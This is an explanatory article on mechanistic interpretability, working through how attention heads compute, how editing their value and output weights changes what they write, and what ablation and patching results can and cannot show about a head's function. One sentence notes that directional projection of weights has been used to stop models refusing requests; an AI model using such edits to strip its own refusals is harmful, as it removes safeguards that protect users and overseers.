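# Editing the value weights of attention heads as evidence of what the heads do

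## What an attention head computes

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It moves information between positions in a text. At the word "it", for example, a head might bring in information about the noun that "it" refers to. Even a small model has over a hundred heads. Training sets their weights, and nobody decides in advance what each head will do, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

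One way to study what an attention head computes is to change its value weights, the matrix that helps determine what information the head carries, and observe how the model's predictions change. For example, a model might stop completing repeated phrases after someone sets one head's value weights to zero. Whether this shows that the head's function was to copy depends first on what the value weights do inside the head.

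### From tokens to predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. The model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. This running vector, which starts as the embedding, is called the residual stream. Information moves between positions only in the attention layers, which contain the heads. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately.

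Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector at a position is the embedding plus everything the layers added there. A layer can delete earlier information only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while a head typically works with 64 or 128, so two heads can easily write in directions that do not overlap.

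Each layer normalises the stream before reading it. Layer normalisation takes the vector h at one position, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts γ and β:

x = γ (h − mean(h)) / sd(h) + β

Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. In standard layer normalization, the subtraction, scaling and shift are the same for every input, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can fold them into the weights that come next. But the size of the division depends on the whole vector, so a change in one part of the stream rescales, usually slightly, everything else that the next layer reads.

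After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. The result is one score for each vocabulary entry, the logit. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which gives probabilities. The log-probability of token t, with logit ℓ_t, is then

log p(t) = ℓ_t − log Σ_u exp(ℓ_u)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Adding 1 to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit means little by itself. Experimenters often report the logit difference instead: the model's score for one answer minus its score for a competing one. The sum over the vocabulary cancels, so the logit difference equals the difference in log-probability. If "Paris" has a logit of 14 and "Rome" one of 11, the difference is 3, and the model gives "Paris" about twenty times the probability of "Rome".

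Heimersheim and Nanda (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024) trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, mainly because it is close to linear in the residual stream. A component that writes a given vector shifts the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other components do. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. However, the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls. If a model already favours the wrong answer, damage that pushes it towards random guessing will look like an improvement, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

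### One head, step by step

Consider a head at position i. Write x_i for the normalised vector there, and x_j for the normalised vector at the current position or any earlier one. The head multiplies x_i by its query weights W_Q to get a query, and each x_j by its key weights W_K to get a key. The score for position j is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension d:

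s_ij = (x_i W_Q + b_Q) · (x_j W_K + b_K) / √d

The b terms are bias vectors, which some models omit. Softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern,

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

whose entries are positive and sum to one over the available positions. To say that position i "attends to" position j means that A_ij is large, and nothing more.

The head then needs something to average. It multiplies each x_j by the value weights W_V, and adds a bias b_V, to get a value vector with d entries. It averages these vectors using the attention pattern, and the output weights W_O map the average back to the width of the residual stream. The vector that the head writes at position i is

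r_i = Σ_j A_ij (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) applies W_O to each value vector before averaging. This gives the same result as applying it afterwards, because matrix multiplication distributes over sums. Each position j therefore has its own vector, (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O, and the attention pattern only sets how much weight each vector gets in the head's output.

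Because the attention weights sum to one, the bias comes out of the average:

r_i = (Σ_j A_ij x_j) W_V W_O + b_V W_O

The second term is a constant that the head writes at every position of every text, regardless of where it attends. In the first term, W_V and W_O appear only as a product, the value-output map. This is a square matrix of low rank. In a model with a 768-dimensional stream and 64-dimensional heads, it is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64.

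The factors W_V and W_O are not unique. For any invertible d × d matrix M, replacing W_V with W_V M, b_V with b_V M and W_O with M⁻¹ W_O leaves the head's output unchanged. A single column of W_V therefore has no meaning apart from W_O.

Standard code hides the fact that heads write separately. It joins the averaged values z¹, z², … of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by one big output matrix. But one can cut the big matrix into blocks of rows, one block per head, and then

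[z¹ z² …] W_O(full) = z¹ W_O¹ + z² W_O² + … = r¹ + r² + …

The attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' writes, plus a shared output bias in models that have one. (In many recent models several heads share one set of key and value weights, but each still makes its own write.)

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) shows the addition in very small models. They were trained on strings of the form "John Mary Mary", where the right continuation is the name that occurs once. A one-layer model with a single head could only give the two names about even odds, but with two heads it was always right. The first head wrote something close to the sum of the two names, and the second wrote something close to the correct name minus the incorrect one, so the incorrect name roughly cancels when the outputs are added. Someone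 who studied only the first head would see it promote both names and might miss that the model solves the task.

Attention heads that write their outputs separately may still perform a function together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, chosen so that few of them matter on any one input. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Even attending to the previous token involved more than one head.

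### Where a head attends and what it writes

In the equation for r_i, the query and key weights affect only A_ij, and the value and output weights affect only the vectors that the head mixes. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second pair the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes for each position it attends to. For a fixed input to the head, replacing W_V with any other matrix leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

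"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the softmaxes inside the heads are constants. The logits are therefore a linear function of the input tokens in the paper's simplified models, which have no MLP layers or layer normalisation.

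The split also limits what a head can do. In a one-layer model, attending to "keep" has the same effect whether the current word is "in" or "at", though its strength can differ. If one head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when reading the weights of their one-layer models.

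Attention patterns alone do not show how much each position contributes to a head's output, because the contribution also depends on the value and output weights. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that the heads of BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, put a great deal of attention on the marker that separates two passages, although changing the amount made little difference to the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vector that each position adds to the output of a BERT head, and found that the marker's contribution was small. The more attention the marker received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). This fits the idea that heads attend to the marker when there is nothing useful to fetch. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although attention was not related to word frequency in this way.

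### A head that copies

The clearest example of a head's function is copying. In a one-layer model, one can read it from the weights by multiplying four matrices, W_E W_V W_O W_U, where W_E holds the token embeddings. Each entry of the product is how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. In a copying head the diagonal is strongly positive, so attending to a token makes that same token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues summarized each head's matrix by the signs of its eigenvalues and counted 10 of the 12 heads in one such model as copying heads. They warn that this summary isn't proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

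Deeper models have a more capable version, the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where an induction head promotes "sat". It takes two heads in different layers:

1. At "sat", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and writes into the residual stream that this token was "cat".
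2. At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query that matches positions with "cat" just before them. The key at "sat" fits, so "sat" gets most of the attention.
3. The value vector at "sat" carries the identity of "sat", and the output weights turn it into a vector that raises the logit of "sat".

The word "sat" barely affects the second step, since the head would attend to the same place if the text read "The cat slept on the mat". The third step depends only on that word. In this example, the two halves are clearly separate within one head but not across heads, because what the previous-token head writes determines where the induction head attends.

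Researchers usually identify induction heads by where they attend. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the standard test, which uses a sequence of 1,000 common tokens, repeated once. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

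A high score establishes only what the query-key half of a head does. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that produced them, a probe of the attention pattern alone identified the relevant examples less well than a probe of the whole head, including its value and output weights.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another input, and the choice of replacement can change the result. If the model gets worse at a task, the component was contributing to that task in some way. Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from a run on a different text. If the texts differ in only one respect, a change in the output shows that the activation carries information about that difference.

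Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", and then repeats the second run with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart from the first. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that ablating the same component would be a less specific test, because the component might matter for recognising that the text is English or that it states a location.

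Both methods change activations during a run and leave the weights unchanged. Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small models without MLP layers and found that almost all of the improvement in prediction from early to late in a text depended on these heads.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the attention half on its own. Scherlis replaced an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the performance lost by ablating the head, and allowing for longer matches recovered another 10%. The textbook description of where the head attends is therefore mostly right, though about a quarter of the effect is still unexplained.

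Behaviour is harder to attribute to particular heads in models with MLP layers. When *Reading Without a Reader* ablated the top induction head of Pythia-70M, a small open model, the model's score for in-context copying fell by 1.41. Ablating the MLP layer at the same depth lowered the score by 2.16. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used the weights to sort heads into groups, then ablated the group richest in induction heads, which removed nearly all of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens. The five heads that the behavioural test had identified accounted for only 60.8% of that ability. The rest depended on other heads in the group, and ablating any one of these alone had almost no effect.

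## What changes when value weights are edited

Ablating an induction head removes everything it writes. An edit to the value weights can be much narrower, and it doesn't change the query and key weights that determine where the head attends. One can also calculate the edit's immediate effect exactly.

### The change in what the head writes

Suppose someone replaces W_V with W_V + D, where D is any matrix of the same shape. Let x̄_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j be the average of the inputs, weighted by the attention pattern. The head's write before and after the edit is

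r_i = x̄_i W_V W_O + b_V W_O

r_i′ = x̄_i (W_V + D) W_O + b_V W_O

and the difference is

r_i′ − r_i = x̄_i D W_O = (Σ_j A_ij x_j) D W_O

This holds however large D is and assumes only that the edit leaves x_j and A_ij unchanged. Both stay the same because the inputs x_j come from earlier layers, and the attention pattern A_ij depends only on those inputs and the query and key weights.

In a small example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the head's value vector has one. The head attends to two positions, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Its value weights are the column (2, 1), its output weights are the row (1, −1), and it has no bias. The values at the two positions are therefore 2 and 1, their weighted average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the head writes 1.8(1, −1) to the residual stream.

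Setting the first entry of W_V to zero makes the head's values independent of the first input direction. Here D is the column (−2, 0) and x̄_i is (0.8, 0.2), so x̄_i D = −1.6. The write falls by 1.6(1, −1), leaving 0.2(1, −1). If token A has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), the head's contribution to their logit difference falls from 3.6 to 0.4, ignoring normalisation.

The same edit has a different effect at a position where the head attends differently. With attention of 0.1 and 0.9, the write would be 1.1(1, −1) before the edit and 0.9(1, −1) after it. The edit removes 18% of the write here, compared with 89% at the first position. The size of the effect therefore depends on the query-key half of the head, even though the edit changes only the value weights. Editing a direction that matters a great deal when the head attends to it will have almost no effect on texts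 where the head attends elsewhere.

A value-weight edit can make the head respond to any direction in its input, but it cannot make the head write outside the span of the rows of W_O, because x̄_i D W_O is a combination of those rows for any D. The head in the example can only write multiples of (1, −1), and a 64-dimensional head in a 768-dimensional stream can only write within a 64-dimensional subspace.

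### Which attention patterns change

In one forward pass over a fixed text, the edited head's attention pattern does not change. Neither do the patterns of the other heads in its layer, since they read the same inputs. The first component that can respond is usually the MLP layer that follows. Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass* that the Pythia models are an exception. Their attention and MLP layers at the same depth read the same input, so the response starts one layer later.

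Editing a head's value weights changes what it writes to the residual stream, which can change the attention patterns of heads in later layers. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways one head can affect a later one, through the later head's queries, keys or values. A change in the queries or keys changes where the later head attends, while a change in the values affects only the information it moves.

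In the induction example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", an earlier head writes at "sat" that the previous token was "cat". Setting that head's value weights to zero removes this information from the key at "sat", so the key no longer matches the induction head's query. Copying then fails, even though the induction head's own weights are intact. The edited head still attends to the previous token, so checking its attention pattern would not reveal the problem.

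Running the edited model with its attention patterns frozen to those of the original model shows how much of an effect comes from changes in where later heads attend. Any effect that remains does not depend on those changes. Elhage and colleagues used frozen patterns to isolate chains of heads connected only through their values, and found that these chains had a small effect in their two-layer model.

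An edit can barely change the output of the edited layers and still have a strong effect on later attention layers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) studied MEMIT, which changes a fact a model recalls by editing MLP weights across several consecutive layers. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, the MLP contributions in the edited layers (4 to 8) hardly differed between the conditions, but the attention contributions in layers 17 to 22 rose sharply. The paper calls this "overattention", though changed values, as well as changed attention patterns, could make the contributions larger. These edits were to MLPs, but attention heads add their output to the same residual stream, and there is no obvious reason why later layers would treat that output differently.

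The effect of an edit on the output also depends on its depth in the model. In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the final logits, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. So when the edited head is early in the model, the exact formula for the change at that head is a poor predictor of the final output.

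Normalisation adds a smaller complication, because changing one head's write rescales everything the next layer reads. *further comments*, the notes accompanying the TransformerLens software library, suggest that one can mostly treat this scaling factor as constant, except for components whose writes make up a good fraction of the stream's total length. Zeroing a head with a large write could fall under that exception.

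All of this assumes that the original and edited models receive the same text. When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its input. Until the edited model first produces a different token, every activation up to and including the edited head's attention pattern matches the original. After that, their inputs differ, so any attention pattern can differ, including the edited head's.

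If the original and edited models each generate their own text, differences between their activations mix the effect of the edit with the effect of reading different words. Experimenters can avoid this by giving both models the same fixed text, a procedure called teacher forcing. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) does so for one ablated head in layer 15. It records the residual stream just after that layer in both models and takes the difference at each position as the effect of the ablation.

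### Scaling, zeroing and removing directions

The simplest edit multiplies W_V by a number c. Here D = (c − 1) W_V, and the head writes

r_i′ = c x̄_i W_V W_O + b_V W_O

Multiplying a head's value weights by ½ halves the part of its output that depends on the text, and multiplying them by −1 reverses that part. Neither edit changes the bias term. Multiplying the weights by 0 leaves only the bias term.

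Multiplying the output weights by c has a slightly different effect, because it also scales the bias term. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* edits heads this way. To remove one head, the experimenters set its 256-column slice of the layer's output matrix to zero, which changed 262,144 weights. In another edit, they halved the weights in the slices of three heads in different layers.

A more selective edit removes one direction from what the head reads. Let u be a column vector of length one in the residual stream, perhaps a direction that distinguishes plural nouns from singular ones. Replacing W_V with (I − u uᵀ) W_V deletes the component along u from each input before the value weights act on it. The write changes by

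−(x̄_i u) (uᵀ W_V W_O)

The first factor is a number, the component of the average input along u. The second is a fixed vector, what the head would write for the input u, without the bias. The query and key weights still read u, so the head may continue to use this plural direction to decide where to attend. Removing u from the residual stream instead would also change the queries and keys.

Removing a direction from what the head *writes* is harder to do with value weights, so the natural edit is to the output weights. If w is a unit column vector, replacing W_O with W_O (I − w wᵀ) ensures that no write has any component along w. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the same algebra for any matrix that writes to the stream, where subtracting a direction from the matrix's output during the run is equivalent to subtracting it from the matrix beforehand. Researchers have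 used this type of projection to stop models refusing requests, though they usually remove the direction from the whole stream in every layer. Editing one head's output weights removes it only from that head's write. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns such directions into weight edits and treats an individual head's output weights as one of its editable units.

A value-weight edit can do the same only if w lies in the space spanned by the rows of W_O. In that case there is a vector c with cᵀ W_O = wᵀ, and the edit is

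D = −W_V W_O w cᵀ

with a matching change to the bias. If w lies outside that space, every value-weight edit that stops the head writing along w also changes its write in some other direction. The two-dimensional head shows this clearly. It writes (1.8, −1.8). Changing the output weights to (0, −1) removes the first coordinate and leaves (0, −1.8). No choice of W_V can produce that vector, because it is not a multiple of (1, −1). The only way to remove the first coordinate through the value weights is to remove the second as well. With 64 dimensions out of 768, most directions that a researcher might choose will lie at least partly outside the head's reach.

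One can also add something new. A rank-one addition has the form D = p qᵀ, where p is a column vector with as many entries as the residual stream and q has one entry per value coordinate. It changes the write by

(x̄_i p) (qᵀ W_O)

The vector p sets what the head responds to, and qᵀ W_O is what it adds in response. If p picks out "France" and qᵀ W_O raises the logit of "Paris", the head will promote "Paris" in proportion to its attention on "France". But it will also do so for any other input that has a component along p. Removing a direction from what the head reads is the special case p = u and qᵀ = −uᵀ W_V. (Edits along singular vectors of the value-output map have this rank-one form too.)

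*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* includes a rank-one edit outside attention that multiplies one column of a weight matrix by −2. This subtracts three times the original column, scaled by that column's input, from the matrix's output. The edit has no effect on texts where that input is zero.

### What remains when the value weights are zero

A head can still produce nonzero output after W_V is set to zero. Every value vector becomes b_V, so the head writes the constant term b_V W_O regardless of where it attends. With b_V = 0.5, the head in the example writes 2.3(1, −1) before the edit and 0.5(1, −1) after it.

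This constant remainder carries no information about the text, so the head can't use it to copy a word or identify a subject. It can still matter to later layers, which were trained with it present, so removing it along with the value weights is a different intervention from removing the weights alone. Neither intervention makes the head write its average output, which includes both the constant and the average of x̄_i W_V W_O over many texts.

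It doesn't matter which head the constant b_V W_O belongs to, because it can be moved into the output bias that the whole layer shares without changing the function the model computes. *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the documentation for TransformerLens' weight-processing functions, describes how to do this by adding b_V W_O for every head to the shared bias and then setting each b_V to zero. In the rewritten model, a head writes nothing when its W_V is zeroed, but the constant is still present in the layer's bias.

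Layer normalisation makes the same point less harmless. When the library folds its scale γ and shift β into the weights that follow, the effective value weights become diag(γ) W_V and the effective value bias becomes b_V + β W_V. Again the model's function is unchanged. But compare what happens when someone then sets the value weights to zero:

- In the original form, β passes through W_V, so zeroing W_V removes its contribution. The remainder is b_V W_O.
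- In the folded form, that contribution is already part of the bias. The remainder is (b_V + β W_V) W_O.

If β were (0.5, 0) in the example without a value bias, then β W_V would equal 1. Zeroing the original value weights would leave nothing, while zeroing the folded ones would leave (1, −1), more than half of the original write of 1.8(1, −1). Two researchers could therefore both report zeroing the value weights of the same head in the same model, yet have tested different edited models. The discrepancy can occur even in models without value biases, because TransformerLens gives them a bias of zeros to hold the contribution of β. The discrepancy disappears in models that have neither a value bias nor a β, as is common with RMSNorm.

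### Single value coordinates have no fixed meaning

An invertible matrix M can always sit between the value and output weights. With W_V M, b_V M and M⁻¹ W_O in place of the originals, M cancels in the contribution from each position j:

(x_j W_V M + b_V M) M⁻¹ W_O = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

The value vectors differ, but they are used only inside the head. In the worked example, where M is a single number, value weights (2, 1) with output weights (1, −1) are equivalent to (4, 2) with (½, −½).

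Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) describe the full extent of this freedom in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. In standard attention without biases, one can also insert an invertible matrix between the query and key weights, and reorder the heads. A theorem from earlier work shows that, except in degenerate cases, there are no other ways to rewrite the layer without changing its function. Rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. This rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so most matrices inserted there no longer cancel. Nothing comes between W_V and W_O, so any invertible matrix can still be inserted there. For a head with 64 dimensions, that leaves 4,096 free numbers on the value side, compared with 64 on the query-key side.

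A single column of W_V is not a natural unit to edit, because zeroing the same column in two heads that behave identically can change their behaviour in different ways. For example, a head with two value coordinates writes its average input unchanged if W_V and W_O are both the identity matrix. Zeroing the first column of W_V then makes the head write nothing for an input of (1, 0). The original head would behave the same way if W_V had rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and W_O were its inverse, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). But with these weights, zeroing the first column of W_V makes the head write (0, 1) for an input of (1, 0).

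Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves a stronger result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two small matrices to its weights. Deleting one coordinate of the inner dimension can change the product by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on how the product is factored, even though every factorization gives the same product before the deletion. An attention head's value-output map is also a product of two matrices with a small inner dimension, so the same algebra applies.

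The problem also affects rules for choosing which heads to remove. Kim ranked attention heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to each weight. Kim then rescaled the query and key weights without changing any prediction, and ranked the heads again. For a model that classifies sentence sentiment, the two rankings disagreed about four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about chance. This was the most extreme result among the larger tests. It involved only queries and keys, but Kim shows that value and output weights allow the same kind of rescaling.

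Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, requires a pruning method to make the same reduction in any two networks that compute the same function. In simple networks without attention, ranking units by how much their activations varied failed this test. After a rescaling that left the network's function unchanged, the overlap between the sets of units kept fell to 0.35, close to the roughly one third expected from random choice.

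The edits from the previous part mostly pass. Scaling all of W_V gives the same result in any coordinates. So does removing a direction u from what the head reads, because u belongs to the residual stream and

(I − u uᵀ) W_V M M⁻¹ W_O = (I − u uᵀ) W_V W_O

The size of D W_O is a better measure for comparing edits between heads than the size of D. Doubling W_V and halving W_O leaves a head's output unchanged, but it doubles the D needed for the same effect. The size of D W_O stays the same.

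TransformerLens has an experimental option for choosing less arbitrary coordinates. It factors the value-output map so that the value coordinates correspond to perpendicular directions in the stream, ordered by how strongly the head responds along them. This gives everyone a common convention, but it doesn't show that each coordinate has a separate function. The coordinates that training produces may not be random either. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues that no standard training algorithm treats all equivalent versions of a transformer alike, so training might favour some coordinates over others. Even if it does, one would need separate evidence that a particular coordinate means something.

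Oskin counts each value coordinate of each head and each MLP unit as one component, and finds that 53 components account for 90% of a typical prediction in one model. Rewriting the heads with a different M could change that count without changing any prediction.

### Heads that share value weights

In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own query and output weights but share one set of key and value weights. An edit D to the shared value weights changes the write of each head h in the group by

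x̄_i^h D W_O^h

The heads attend to different positions, so x̄_i^h differs between them, and their output weights also differ. A single edit may therefore remove one head's main function and barely affect another's. If behaviour changes, we cannot tell from the edit alone which head was responsible.

Sharing W_V also leaves less freedom to change coordinates. To preserve the model's function, multiplying the shared W_V by M requires multiplying the output weights of every head in the group by M⁻¹. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* and Kim both note that rescaling the values needs one factor for the whole group. To edit a single head, one can change its slice of the output matrix, which it doesn't share. Halving that slice has exactly the same effect as halving W_V and b_V in a head with its own value weights.

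### When a weight edit equals an activation intervention

Replacing W_V with W_V + D has the same effect as leaving the weights alone and adding x_j D to the head's value vector at every position j, in every forward pass. Adding x̄_i D W_O to the head's write at every position i is also equivalent. These are different ways of implementing one intervention, and they produce the same model outputs, apart from rounding.

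An intervention on a head's value vectors is equivalent to a fixed edit of its value weights and bias when it makes the vectors the same affine function (a linear map plus a constant) of the head's input at every position of every text. For example, multiplying every value vector by a matrix T changes the weights to W_V T and the bias to b_V T, while adding a constant vector to every value vector changes only b_V. Asiaee similarly proves that fixing an activation at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adding its constant contribution to the next bias, provided the next step is affine. Replacing a head's output with its average over many texts is therefore also a weight edit if the average is the same at every position.

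These equivalences are exact because the added vector depends on the current input in the same way that the effect of the weight edit does. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) covers the more general relation between training a model's weights and shifting its activations. It establishes an equivalence only to first order, and states that the equivalence may fail when the changes are large.

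Most activation patching does not correspond to a weight edit, because a typical patch replaces the head's write at only one position with its write from another text. In the induction example, the previous-token head's useful write is at "sat". Patching its write at the final "cat" would leave the useful write in place, and copying would continue. Zeroing the head's value weights would change its writes at both positions, and copying would fail. These results don't contradict each other, because the patch tests only the write at "cat".

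Another intervention changes the value vector of a single token. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, call it Value Zeroing. They set one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer and measure how far the layer's output moves at the other positions. For each head, the write at position i loses

A_ij (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

Editing a head's value weights leaves its queries and keys intact, so its attention pattern does not change. Deleting a token's input would be less informative about what the head does, because it would also change the pattern, and the result would mix the effect of losing that token's content with the effect of redistributing attention.

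Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on grammatical agreement in BERT. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for instance, the missing word must agree with "pictures". BERT got such choices right 96% of the time, so it presumably used the relevant word. Value Zeroing gave that word more weight than the other methods did, and raw attention weights identified it less well than random scores did. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied Value Zeroing to models that generate text.

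Value Zeroing shows which token the layer depends on. A weight edit cannot select a token by its position, because the same W_V is applied at every position. The nearest equivalent is to edit W_V so that it maps the direction of that token's input to zero, but this also changes the value of every other token whose input has a component in that direction.

Some experiments change the attention weights instead. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, studied prompts that state a falsehood, for instance that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then repeat the sentence without its last word for the model to complete. They multiplied the attention that particular heads gave to the false answer by a factor α, sometimes as high as 10, which changes the head's write by

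(α − 1) A_ij (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

If one attention weight is increased and the others are left unchanged, they no longer sum to one, and the value bias no longer contributes a fixed amount. This change strengthens one token's value relative to the others at one position, which no fixed edit to the value weights can do in general.

Multiplying a head's attention weights by α at every position scales the head's whole output by α. This is equivalent to scaling W_V and b_V together, or W_O alone. Campregher and colleagues point out that an earlier paper on the same question did not specify whether it had rescaled all positions or only one. They inferred from its different results that it had rescaled all of them. A phrase such as "we increased the strength of the head" can describe either edit.

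The table applies these interventions to the two-dimensional head. Each entry is the number that multiplies (1, −1) in the head's write.

| Intervention | No bias | b_V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Halve W_V | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Halve W_O | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Set W_V to zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove the first input direction from W_V | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Set the first token's value vector to zero | 0.2 | 0.3 |
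| Double the attention on the first token only | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Double the attention on both tokens | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Without a bias, removing the first input direction has the same effect as zeroing the first token's value vector, but only because the second input, (0, 1), has no component along that direction. If the second input were (1, 1), its value would be 3 and the head would write 2.2(1, −1) before any edit. Removing the direction would leave 0.2(1, −1), while zeroing the first token's value would leave 0.6(1, −1). Real inputs are rarely perpendicular, so an edit aimed at one token's content will usually also change what the head carries from other tokens.

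## The argument from a value-weight edit to a head's function

Researchers can use algebra to calculate how a value-weight edit changes the head's own write. They usually make such edits to learn what the head does for the model, which they cannot calculate this way. They argue that because editing head h's value weights changes behaviour B, h performs function F.

Suppose zeroing a head's value weights stops the model from completing repeated phrases. Then B is completing repeated phrases, and F might be "copies the token that came after the last occurrence of the current one". The argument needs five premises to get from this observation about the whole model's output to a conclusion about the computation inside one head.

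1. The edit changes only what h writes. If h shares its value weights with three other heads, zeroing them silences all four, and any of the four could have been doing the copying.
2. Later layers receive states they could normally meet. Training fitted those layers to the residual streams that the intact model produces. On a very different stream they may make errors that have nothing to do with the missing information.
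3. The rest of the network works as before. If other heads start copying once h stops, the drop in B understates what h normally contributes.
4. The effect is specific to B. A model that has become worse at everything has also become worse at repeated phrases.
5. The weights of h itself implement F. A head can matter to copying because it supplies something that the copying head needs.

The first four premises support the claim that h contributes to B in the unedited model, but they don't establish how it contributes. In the induction example, zeroing the value weights of the previous-token head stops the copying, and all four premises could hold for that edit. However, a different head copies "sat" into the prediction, so the conclusion would be false, and the edited model's behaviour would not show this.

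The fifth premise is therefore the only one that mentions F, and it is very close to the conclusion. Assuming it because the edit worked is circular. The premise needs separate evidence, such as a reading of the head's value-output map or a test of where the head attends.

### Importance, necessity, sufficiency, content and function

An experiment that fails to establish a head's function may still establish a weaker claim. There are at least four such claims, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

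A head is *important* for a behaviour if changing it affects the behaviour more than a comparable change elsewhere would. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to amounts of evidence. Each prompt contained 200 symbols of two kinds, followed by a request for one of two words, neither of which was correct. They measured how far the logit difference between the words moved when the count of one symbol rose from 50 to 150, and called this change the count effect.

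They then tested some of the heads on a task in ordinary English. The model received sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and had to answer whether one state had more support than the other. It was right 77.2% of the time. Ablating eight heads chosen using only the symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The eight heads are therefore important for the task, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show whether they process the reports or help to produce a "yes" or "no".

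A head is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without its contribution. When all the copies of the counted symbol came first, ablating a single head (head 2 in layer 10) removed 90.6% of the count effect. This is about as clear as ablation results get, but the effect was small to begin with (a logit difference of 0.24) and came from one fixed pair of prompts. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that ablation mainly tests necessity. They add that ablating a head with several unrelated functions disrupts all of them at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not what it does.

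A head is *sufficient* if supplying its contribution produces the behaviour in a run that would otherwise lack it. Li and colleagues replaced the same head's contribution with its average over prompts with the opposite count. This reproduced the count effect with a score of 0.974, where 1 is a perfect match. The rest of the model was still running, so the head was sufficient only in combination with it. Li and colleagues therefore use "necessity" and "sufficiency" only for the results of these particular tests.

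A head can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary for it, as when two heads both copy the right token and either may be enough. Li and colleagues searched for sets of heads under different scoring rules and averaged the results over four orderings of the symbols. Sets chosen only for how much of the effect their removal destroyed scored 0.890 on removal and 0.645 on recovery, while sets chosen only for recovery scored 0.725 and 0.895. A researcher who runs only ablations will therefore find a somewhat different list of heads from one who runs only patches.

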